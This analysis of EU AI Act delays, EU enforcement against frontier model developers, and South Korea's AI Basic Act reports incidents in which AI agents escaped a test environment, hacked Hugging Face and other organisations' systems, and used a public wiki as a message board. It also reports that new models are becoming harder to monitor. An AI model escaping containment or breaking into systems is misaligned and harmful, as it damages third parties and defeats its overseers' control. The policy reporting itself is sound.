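EU ministers discussed a delay on 5 June. Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that Virkkunen told them the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts" if standards and guidelines were late. Czechia wanted two more years for everything not yet in force. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, supported simpler rules but opposed a halt, saying, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

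Later that month the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He called the rules "confusing" because they were due to take effect without common standards. His call prompted dozens of start-ups and investors to write their own letter warning against "a rushed ticking time bomb", BeBeez reported.

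The best-known appeal came on 3 July, when the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral AI, asked von der Leyen for a two-year "clock-stop" (Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group launched at the Paris summit, published their letter.

| Who | What to postpone | Main ground |
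|---|---|---|
| Czech government | Everything not yet in force, by two years | Companies need more time |
| CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group | Duties for general-purpose models | Code and guidelines missing |
| Swedish prime minister | The Act's remaining stages | No common standards |
| Start-ups and investors | The Act's rollout | Rushed implementation |
| Heads of large companies | High-risk duties and duties for general-purpose models, by two years | Missing guidance; unclear and overlapping rules |

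Most of these appeals were based on missing standards or guidance, which would justify a delay only until those were ready. The company heads also wanted time "for further simplification of the new rules", so they saw a delay partly as a chance to narrow the duties before anyone had to follow them. They complained that the rules were complex but did not estimate the cost of compliance. When Draghi called in September for a pause on the high-risk rules, his reasons also went beyond late standards.

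### From a public refusal to a proposal

The Commission rejected the company heads' request the next day. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". According to the transcript, the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he said the Commission had to enforce the deadlines because Parliament and the member states had written them into law.

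The Commission could not suspend the deadlines by itself, as Regnier said, but it could propose a law to change them, and he did not rule that out. He said that the Commission took industry's concerns "extremely seriously" and mentioned a simplification package due later in the year. When a journalist pointed out that the standards were not expected until the summer of 2026, he replied that they would "be ready when they will be ready". Kristersson continued to press the Commission that month, asking von der Leyen for a grace period in a letter that MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025) later made public.

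On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) attributes the need for a delay to a lack of standards and guidance, and to member states' lateness in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act and the bodies that would check products. The duties would start once standards or other support became available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system.

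The Commission estimated that its AI amendments would save €297 million to €433 million. That is very little for an economy the size of the EU's, so the main argument for the delay was the missing standards.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no other options worth comparing. That argument is unconvincing for the delay, since the EU could have chosen a shorter one or postponed only the duties that depended on standards.

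### Negotiations in Parliament and Council

In their January 2026 response, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted that some reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective", but asked legislators to consider whether the original timetable could stay (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They also doubted that a movable deadline would give companies legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

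Under the Commission's plan, a company would not have known its deadline until shortly before the duties began, unless it assumed the latest possible date. The member states preferred fixed dates. Denmark welcomed "definitive deadlines" in written comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in February and March. Fixed dates make preparation easier, but they prevent the duties from starting sooner if the standards are ready early.

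Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed about AI in regulated products, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. They had little time, because the high-risk duties would start on 2 August without a new law. They reached a deal early on 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026).

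Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57. Another 174 members abstained, more than a quarter of those who took part. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for high-risk systems.

The law's official justification is mostly that standards and authorities were not ready. Politicians emphasized growth more. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, called the law's adoption "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union" in a statement reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

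### The new dates and the weaker duties

The amended dates come from the law itself, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
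| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Other transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| National test environments for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Bans on intimate images without consent and on child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The duties for general-purpose models also stayed on schedule, although the company heads had asked for a delay there too.

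Parliament and the Council resisted some of the Commission's proposed loosening. The original Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The Commission proposed to replace this with a duty on governments and on itself to promote such knowledge. The final law kept a duty on companies, but they now have to support their staff's learning rather than guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

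A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in a sensitive area, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring these providers to register such systems in a public EU database. Legislators again narrowed the duty instead of repealing it, keeping the requirement but shortening the form.

The EU went further for AI in products. A component that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission has to write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028. How much this reduces protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

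The law also allows simplified technical documentation for medium-sized companies just above the usual limit for small businesses, and it caps their fines at the lower of two ceilings.

### What the EU tightened

The Commission's November proposal did not include either ban. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, legislators added the ban on "nudification", the creation of sexual images of real people without their consent, after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

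Besides apps built for the purpose, the bans cover general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major technical changes, if the developer sells them without taking reasonable steps to prevent it. A business that uses such a system breaks the bans only if it sets out to make such images. The rule on adults covers realistic pictures of identifiable people, whereas the rule on children also covers entirely synthetic material.

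The law also gave the Commission's AI Office more power. With some exceptions, such as policing and finance, the office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

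These powers will matter only if the AI Office has the staff to use them. The European Commission estimated that the new tasks would take the equivalent of 53 full-time employees, and that it could fill 15 of those positions by moving existing staff.

### A hiring tool launched in October 2026

Suppose that in October 2026 a software company launches a tool that ranks job applicants and interviews them through a chatbot. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The table shows which duties apply to the tool under the original timetable and the amended one.

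| From | Original timetable | Amended timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in October 2026 | Bans, such as the one on emotion recognition at work; staff training; telling applicants that they are talking to a machine; all high-risk duties | The same bans; the weaker training duty; telling applicants that they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2027 | No change | High-risk duties, but only if the tool's design changes significantly from this date |
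| 2 August 2030 | No change | High-risk duties if the tool is meant for public authorities |

Under the amended timetable, the developer can sell the tool without first making human oversight possible or dealing with risks such as bias. If private employers are the only customers, the high-risk duties may never apply.

The original Act already exempted systems launched before 2 August 2026, but the delay moved that cut-off to 2 December 2027, as Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* explains. A tool launched in March 2026 would have qualified for the exemption under either version. The change affects systems launched in the 16 months between the two dates, and older ones that their developers redesign in that period.

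The date of the first sale applies to every later copy. A developer that sells the tool to one employer in October 2026 can still sell the same version to others in 2029. The exemption also covers the employers, as it does all "operators", which include businesses that use a system, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

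How long a tool stays exempt will depend on what counts as a significant change. The law's preamble says the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", but then says a "significant change" ends it. A developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a routine update qualifies. Hiring software changes often, so many tools may lose the exemption within a few years. But the clause gives developers a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, even ones that would make a tool fairer.

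Applicants still have some protection because data protection law and workplace discrimination law apply to the tool. But an applicant who suspects discrimination usually has to complain first, and may not know that software ranked the applications.

### Objections to the delay

The most direct objection to the delay is that people lose protection while AI spreads. The EDPB and EDPS worried about its effect on fundamental rights in such a fast-changing field. Supporters can answer that the duties would have done little good in August 2026, since some countries did not yet have an authority to enforce them and companies lacked standards to follow. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, a business group, argued in *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI* (2025) that rules must be workable before they apply.

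The wider exemption is the most serious flaw in the delay, because the missing standards justify only a later start. The EU could have postponed the duties to December 2027 and then applied them to every system launched after August 2026, perhaps with some extra time to adapt. Reed Smith notes that, as early as 2021, the data protection authorities had opposed exempting systems already on the market.

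Critics also complained that the EU was rewarding late preparation. In July 2025, 43 organisations, including Amnesty International and the consumer group BEUC, signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They regretted that companies used the missing standards to argue for a pause, since industry representatives were "mainly responsible for delaying this process".

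The letter gives little evidence for that claim. Even if it is true, a start-up that had no part in writing the standards should not suffer for delays caused by those who did. The criticism fits the member states better, because they were late setting up their own authorities and then voted in the Council for a delay partly justified by that lateness.

A third worry is that one delay makes another more likely. Kai Zenner, who ran Voss's office, said that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations on the Act that its deadlines were too short. But he told Andrews that the worst outcome would be for the EU to seem to give up its plans over "just a little bit of opposition".

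The fixed dates only partly solve the problem of late standards. The standards bodies were aiming to finish the main standards around the end of 2026, which would give companies about a year to prepare for December 2027. Virkkunen reportedly thought companies needed about that long, so the length of the delay was not arbitrary. The preamble also calls for the Commission to have guidance and standards ready in time "to avoid further delays". But the preamble is not binding, and if the standards are late again, companies will be able to make the same argument in 2027 that they made in 2025.

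### Further loosening

The amended Act already provides for more loosening. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must decide where similar requirements in the laws on particular products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, can replace the Act's high-risk requirements. It may allow this only where those laws protect people at least as well, and either Parliament or the Council can block its decision within three months.

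Broader changes are possible too. The Commission presented the Omnibus as consistent with its "Digital Fitness Check", a wider review of EU digital law. The company heads had asked for that review to bring a "decisive pivot" towards lighter regulation, and wanted simpler rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems.

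## EU rules on frontier models that were not delayed

The EU did not delay the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, the part of the Act most relevant to catastrophic risk. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. But the Commission's AI Office has only about 40 people working on AI safety and relies heavily on what companies tell it. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing.

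### Why these duties kept their dates

The Commission postponed the high-risk duties because makers of high-risk systems had no technical standards to follow and some member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Neither reason applied to general-purpose models. Their developers had a code of practice from July 2025, and the Commission supervises the models itself. Delaying the model duties would also have suspended rules that already applied when the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025.

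The French AI safety centre CeSIA argues in *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* that the Commission could have found a stopgap for high-risk systems too, because Article 41 of the Act allows it to write provisional "common specifications" to avoid a delay. If that is right, the Commission treated the two sets of duties differently partly by choice.

The EU left the model duties on schedule in both its November proposal and the final law it adopted in June 2026, although European company heads and the US government wanted a delay. Alarm about rogue AI agents cannot explain the decision, because it came before July, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

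### What developers of the most capable models must do

Article 55 of the Act gives providers of the most capable models four extra duties: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms at issue: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

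The Commission's questions to companies between August and November 2026 suggest how it interprets each duty. The table draws on Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

| Duty | What the Commission asked |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | How much access outside evaluators get to a model |
| Risk reduction | How companies act on outside safety advice and monitor a model's use after release |
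| Incident reporting | How many incidents happened, and where they affected the EU |
| Security | How companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model |

### The code of practice

The code of practice turns these general duties into steps a company can follow, including evaluations by outsiders. A company that refuses to sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

While experts were still drafting the code, politicians who had negotiated the Act worried that the code would be too weak. In March 2025, Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states, joined other negotiators in asking the Commission for a "clear, concrete and strong" text (Benifei and Artigas, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). They wanted Virkkunen to reject any code that failed to protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

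The drafters probably softened the code. Google, at least, found the final version closer to Europe's economic goals than the first. But the code kept a chapter on safety and security, and the Commission still counts threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers must address.

The larger weakness is that compliance still depends partly on criteria the companies set themselves, as Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026). A developer chooses what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and it does not have to disclose that it made these choices. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and mean quite different things by a safe model.

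Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X, the Elon Musk company behind the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

X signed only the chapter on severe risks, which suggests that these were not the most contentious subject. The other chapters cover transparency and copyright, and many companies seem to be doing badly on copyright. Euractiv found that many developers had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none.

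### The powers that began in August 2026

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Commission's approach in the first year, before it could impose fines, as "very cooperative" (in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained four powers, which *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out article by article.

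| Power | What the Commission can do | What happens before or after |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | If a company ignores a request, a second one can lead to a fine |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Demand access and test the model, or have others test it | Refusing access can lead to a fine |
| Order measures (Article 93) | Make a provider reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A formal dialogue usually comes first, and the Commission can make a company's promises binding |
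| Impose fines (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Also covers false, incomplete or misleading answers |

The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with annual turnover below €500 million. A developer with annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Withdrawing a model from the EU could cost its developer more than that, but it would also hurt European businesses that had built products on it. That harm makes withdrawal the hardest threat for the Commission to carry out. Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely but advises these businesses to plan for a second supplier.

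The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so for now the powers mainly affect newer ones.

A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 adds procedural rules on how a provider must give technical access to a model, how the Commission picks independent experts, and how a company can see the file and respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

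The Commission can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can issue an alert about a model by a simple majority, which allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and ask for changes. An alert can also lead the Commission to place the model under the stricter duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model.

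### From first requests to questions about incidents

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Some developers of the "most advanced" models also received questions about security and safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them.

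In mid-September, Cornelißen wrote that the requests had gone mainly to companies outside those informal talks, and that the Commission had not yet said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

In a smaller incident, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to The Next Web, which Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

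Regnier was much sharper on 11 September. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and a second case, in which an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three other organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the two companies had earlier volunteered some documents, but the AI Office found them inadequate.

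In November the Commission sent the two companies more questions about how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices after the incidents, and about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. None of these requests is a finding that either company broke the law.

### Whether the Act covers testing

According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the inquiry has a basic legal problem because the Act exempts research, testing and development, and the agents escaped during testing, before the companies had put the models on the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to those activities, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as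 putting an agent into service.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, conceded that "we won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading fits the exemption better, since losing control of a model doesn't amount to offering it for sale, but the Commission's is closer to the purpose of the law. Loss of control is on its list of systemic risks, and an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks other computers is a very clear example.

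Even if the Commission is right, it could act only after an escape had affected Europe. Yet it is also asking about prevention. Virkkunen said in October that its first requests included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That is an ordinary security question for a model already on the market, but if the model is still in development, the Commission may be able to ask but not to order an improvement.

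### Staff and self-reporting

Soares reported that in July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Virkkunen had earlier told Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The EU has a legal right to see models, which Britain's AI Security Institute lacks, but it has far fewer people to use that right than the institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists.

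More staff may not solve this soon. Soares found that the Commission had only proposed 38 additional posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described 38 people as already joining the office. The Commission had also calculated a shortfall of 38 staff for its new tasks under the Omnibus, so the new posts may go largely to supervising chatbots and other AI systems rather than to testing frontier models.

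The office has so few people that it has to rely on what developers report about their own models. The threat of a fine for misleading answers helps only if somebody can find out that an answer is misleading.

The EU has begun to look for other ways to check models. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. The AI Office has asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations (European Commission's *Call for participants*), and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. These teams would learn more than they could from any questionnaire, but would need the same scarce specialists.

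### Demands for full enforcement

Some complaints about weak enforcement came from Axel Voss, a member of von der Leyen's German party. He and four other members of the European Parliament wrote a letter about the AI Office's resources on 18 May 2026. The EU was then having trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By early October, the criticism also covered the pace of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

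Voss is not hostile to business, and his office had warned that the Act's deadlines were too short. He can consistently want more time for companies that lack standards to follow and enough inspectors to enforce the rules that already apply.

In November a broader group wrote to the EU's heads of government. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, signed the letter with two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They asked the EU to follow up its information requests, if necessary, with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted it to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about matters such as computing power and test results, and to support an international body for AI.

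The call for verification is the most urgent of these. The Commission would struggle to defend a fine or a withdrawal in court without evidence of its own, and evaluating the model is the obvious way to get it. A fine on an American developer would also risk another trade threat from President Trump, who announced an investigation the day after the EU fined Google.

The Commission does not think it needs new rules. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing ones were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). An official had told Soares in July that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. That is a reasonable way to begin, and the law generally requires a dialogue before an order. But Virkkunen's view depends on an interpretation of the testing exemption that no court has confirmed.

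Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had called in the summer for active enforcement, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". Counted from 2 August 2026, that period ends between early November and early February 2027. In late November the Commission was still gathering information.

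## A law in force without fines: South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, while the EU was still negotiating a delay to its own rules. Companies must already comply, but the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, promised not to fine them or investigate most breaches for at least a year. Once the grace period ends, the largest possible fine will be 30 million won, or about $20,000.

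### What the Act requires

The Act covers companies that develop AI or offer products or services built on it. It also applies to foreign systems that affect users or markets in South Korea, according to the law firm Cooley. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it does not ban any uses of AI, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* points out. AI used only for defence or national security is exempt.

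The most widely applicable duties concern transparency. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and they must mark AI-generated content. An invisible watermark can be enough for ordinary content, but a deepfake needs a label that people can clearly recognise, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

Companies have more duties when their AI is high-impact. CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including energy, medical devices, nuclear facilities, hiring and lending, transport and the assessment of school pupils. A system in one of these areas counts as high-impact only if it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Companies decide this themselves and can ask the ministry to confirm it. If the system qualifies,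 they must manage its risks, be able to explain its results, protect users, assign people to supervise it and keep records for five years.

Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the ministry. This duty applies only if a model meets three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
- it uses state-of-the-art technology;
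- it is likely to have a widespread and significant effect on basic rights.

A foreign company without an office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any one of three thresholds. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, lists them as total annual revenue of $662 million, annual AI revenue of $6.6 million, or a million daily users in South Korea. The US could challenge this requirement under its trade deal with South Korea because it applies only to foreign companies.

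A company that breaks one of these duties does not always face a fine straight away.

| Duty | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|
| Tell users in advance about generative or high-impact AI | Fine |
| Label generated content, including deepfakes | Order to correct; fine if the company ignores it |
| Manage the risks of high-impact AI | Order to correct; fine if the company ignores it |
| Assess and reduce the risks of the largest models | Order to correct; fine if the company ignores it |
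| Appoint a domestic representative | Fine |
| Assess the effect of high-impact AI on basic rights | None, since companies only have to make an effort |

It is unclear which models, if any, the rules for the largest models cover. The ministry named none when it announced the threshold, and none appear in the summaries by DLA Piper, Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration. The threshold is ten times the EU's and the same as California's. The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min predicted in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that very few models would ever meet it. That prediction may prove wrong as developers use more computing power, but the ministry could still exclude a model under the other two conditions.

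### How the ministry lightened the load

The Act left many details to an enforcement decree and guidelines, which the ministry could write without another vote in parliament. In the nine months before the Act took effect, the ministry used them to narrow the duties and soften enforcement.

| Date | Step | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Statement on the decree | Raised the possibility of softer rules on investigations |
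| 8 September 2025 | First draft of the decree | Set the computing threshold, added exemptions and announced a grace period for fines |
| 29 October 2025 | Minister's answer in parliament | Raised the possibility of a grace period for investigations too |
| 12 November 2025 | Formal draft | Promised that the grace period for fines would last at least a year |
| 22 January 2026 | Final decree and guidelines | Took effect with lighter labelling rules and a pause on most investigations |

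The government first moved to ease the investigation clause after companies objected to the ministry's power to investigate them on the basis of a report, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. A later version of the decree lets officials decline to investigate if they already have enough evidence or if the complainant has an improper purpose.

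Under the September draft, the notice and labelling duties did not apply to AI that a company uses only for internal business, or to products whose use of AI is obvious. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, by lawyers at Lee & Ko, says the ministry had consulted companies, academics and civil society more than 70 times. The ministry could have used the decree to add areas to the list of high-impact AI, but Min notes that it chose not to.

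The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* justifies two further provisions as ways to avoid duplicate regulation. If a developer has met its duties for high-impact AI, a business that offers a service based on the system does not have to repeat them. A company that takes similar measures under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, also counts as complying with the Act. Avoiding duplication is reasonable for paperwork, but it is riskier when a service provider uses a system in a way the developer did not foresee, because the developer's precautions may not fit the new use.

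The final guidelines distinguished content that stays inside a service, such as a character's speech in a game, from content that people download or share. Companies have more freedom in how they label content that stays inside the service, according to a newsletter published by Chambers.

### What the ministry can still enforce

The law's duties still apply during the grace period, but Shin & Kim write that fines, investigations and orders to correct a breach are suspended. The ministry made an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, which it can still investigate and fine. It has not published a precise test for what is serious enough. A fatal error by a medical AI system would probably qualify, but an unlabelled deepfake advertisement probably would not.

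Other laws apply in full. The data protection authority can act against misuse of personal information, and making sexual deepfakes for distribution can bring up to five years in prison, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

### What the maximum fine amounts to

In the EU, a company with annual sales of €10 billion could be fined up to 3% of those sales, or €300 million, for breaking its duties for a high-risk or general-purpose system. In South Korea, the same company would pay at most 30 million won, or about €17,000.

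South Korea's maximum fine is the same for companies of every size, so it is a heavier burden on small ones. For a start-up with annual sales of 500 million won, the 30 million won maximum is 6% of revenue. That is enough to worry the companies the government most wants to encourage, but the same fine is too small to influence the largest ones.

An order to suspend a service could hurt a large company far more than a fine, but the Act's penalty for ignoring one is again at most 30 million won. Large companies will probably obey anyway, mainly to protect their reputation and their relations with the government rather than to avoid the fine.

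### The aim of a top-three AI power

President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, wants South Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the draft decree an "institutional cornerstone" for that aim. The government's action plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (National AI Strategy Committee, 2026), has twelve areas, none with "safety" in its title. They include computing infrastructure, skilled workers, Korean AI models and regulatory reform.

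The committee that wrote the plan got a new name under Lee. Its name was the "National Artificial Intelligence Committee" in the Act as first published (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025). In the same article of the amended text, it is the "Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), usually called the National AI Strategy Committee in English. Min saw the change as a shift from oversight to economic growth.

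As with Britain's safety institute, the committee's name is weak evidence of a shift from safety to growth. The committee coordinates policy while the ministry enforces the Act, and the original law already had a chapter on promoting the AI industry. The amendment's other changes are more informative. They add support for the cost of using AI and a legal basis for new research institutes, but they also strengthen protection for people who have difficulty using AI.

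Public spending also supports the growth aim. Stimson's analysis reports a plan to invest 8.6 trillion won, about $5.7 billion, in research on strategic technologies, including AI. The state is also providing four teams with computing power and data to build Korean foundation models, partly to reduce the country's dependence on foreign ones. In August 2026 the ministry announced that the research group Epoch AI had listed models from all four as notable, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026).

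The loosening began before Lee's government, however. The ministry was already considering softer rules on investigations in April 2025, two months before he took office. Both main parties supported the law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 by 260 votes to one.

### Start-ups' complaints

In December 2025 the industry group Startup Alliance published a survey of 101 AI start-ups. Only 2% had a compliance plan and were preparing for the Act. In *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI*, the Korea Herald's Jie (2026) reported that some companies had delayed products because they did not know what the law required. One industry source said there was "no way to know" whether a product would count as high-impact AI. One lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until January 2029.

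The survey shows that start-ups were not preparing, but it does not show that the duties were too heavy for them. Some may have had little to prepare, since many AI products are not high-impact and need only notices and labels. There is better evidence for the complaint that the rules are unclear. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (Cho Byeo-ri, 2026) reports that companies had sent 461 online questions to the ministry's help desk by September 2026, including 212 about transparency and 117 about the definition of high-impact AI.

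Invisible watermarks are one source of confusion. The guidelines allow them, but a company that uses one must also tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Companies object that this removes most of the advantage of an invisible mark. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, thinks a "significant" effect is too open to interpretation and wants binding legislation, rather than ministry notices, to define it.

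### The people the Act leaves out

Civil society groups object that the Act does too little for people harmed by AI. They told the Korea Herald that the law could be largely symbolic without independent oversight or meaningful penalties. They also wanted stricter checks on biased algorithms and biometric surveillance. South Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree was vague enough to create loopholes.

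The gap is easiest to see in hiring. The Act distinguishes companies that provide AI from "users", who receive an AI product or service and have no duties. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants appears to be a user. The software company must tell the employer that the product uses AI, but a rejected applicant is not the software company's customer and may never find out. People affected by AI have a right under the Act to ask for an explanation, as far as one is technically and reasonably possible, but this is of little use to applicants who do not know that software was involved.

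Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee said in November 2026 that the Act lacked adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*). Higher fines would not solve this problem, because fines go to the state.

### The case for minimum regulation

The ministry describes its approach as promotion before regulation, with only the "minimum necessary requirements". It argues the grace period gives companies time to prepare, and it promised advice and money to help with certification and impact assessments. But it did not want to postpone the law itself. Lim Mun-yeong, then vice-chair of the strategy committee, said the country could not "delay indefinitely" without harming its competitiveness. Officials thought clear rules early would spare companies disruption later.

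This is a good argument for starting with advice rather than fines. Companies can test the rules and report problems before a mistake costs them money, and the ministry can correct its guidelines. But the argument does not justify keeping the maximum fine so low afterwards, or giving people affected by high-impact AI less information than the customers who buy it. The government also hoped to provide clarity early, but the help desk's figures show that companies were still unsure about basic definitions eight months after the Act took effect.

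### Whether the grace period is a moratorium

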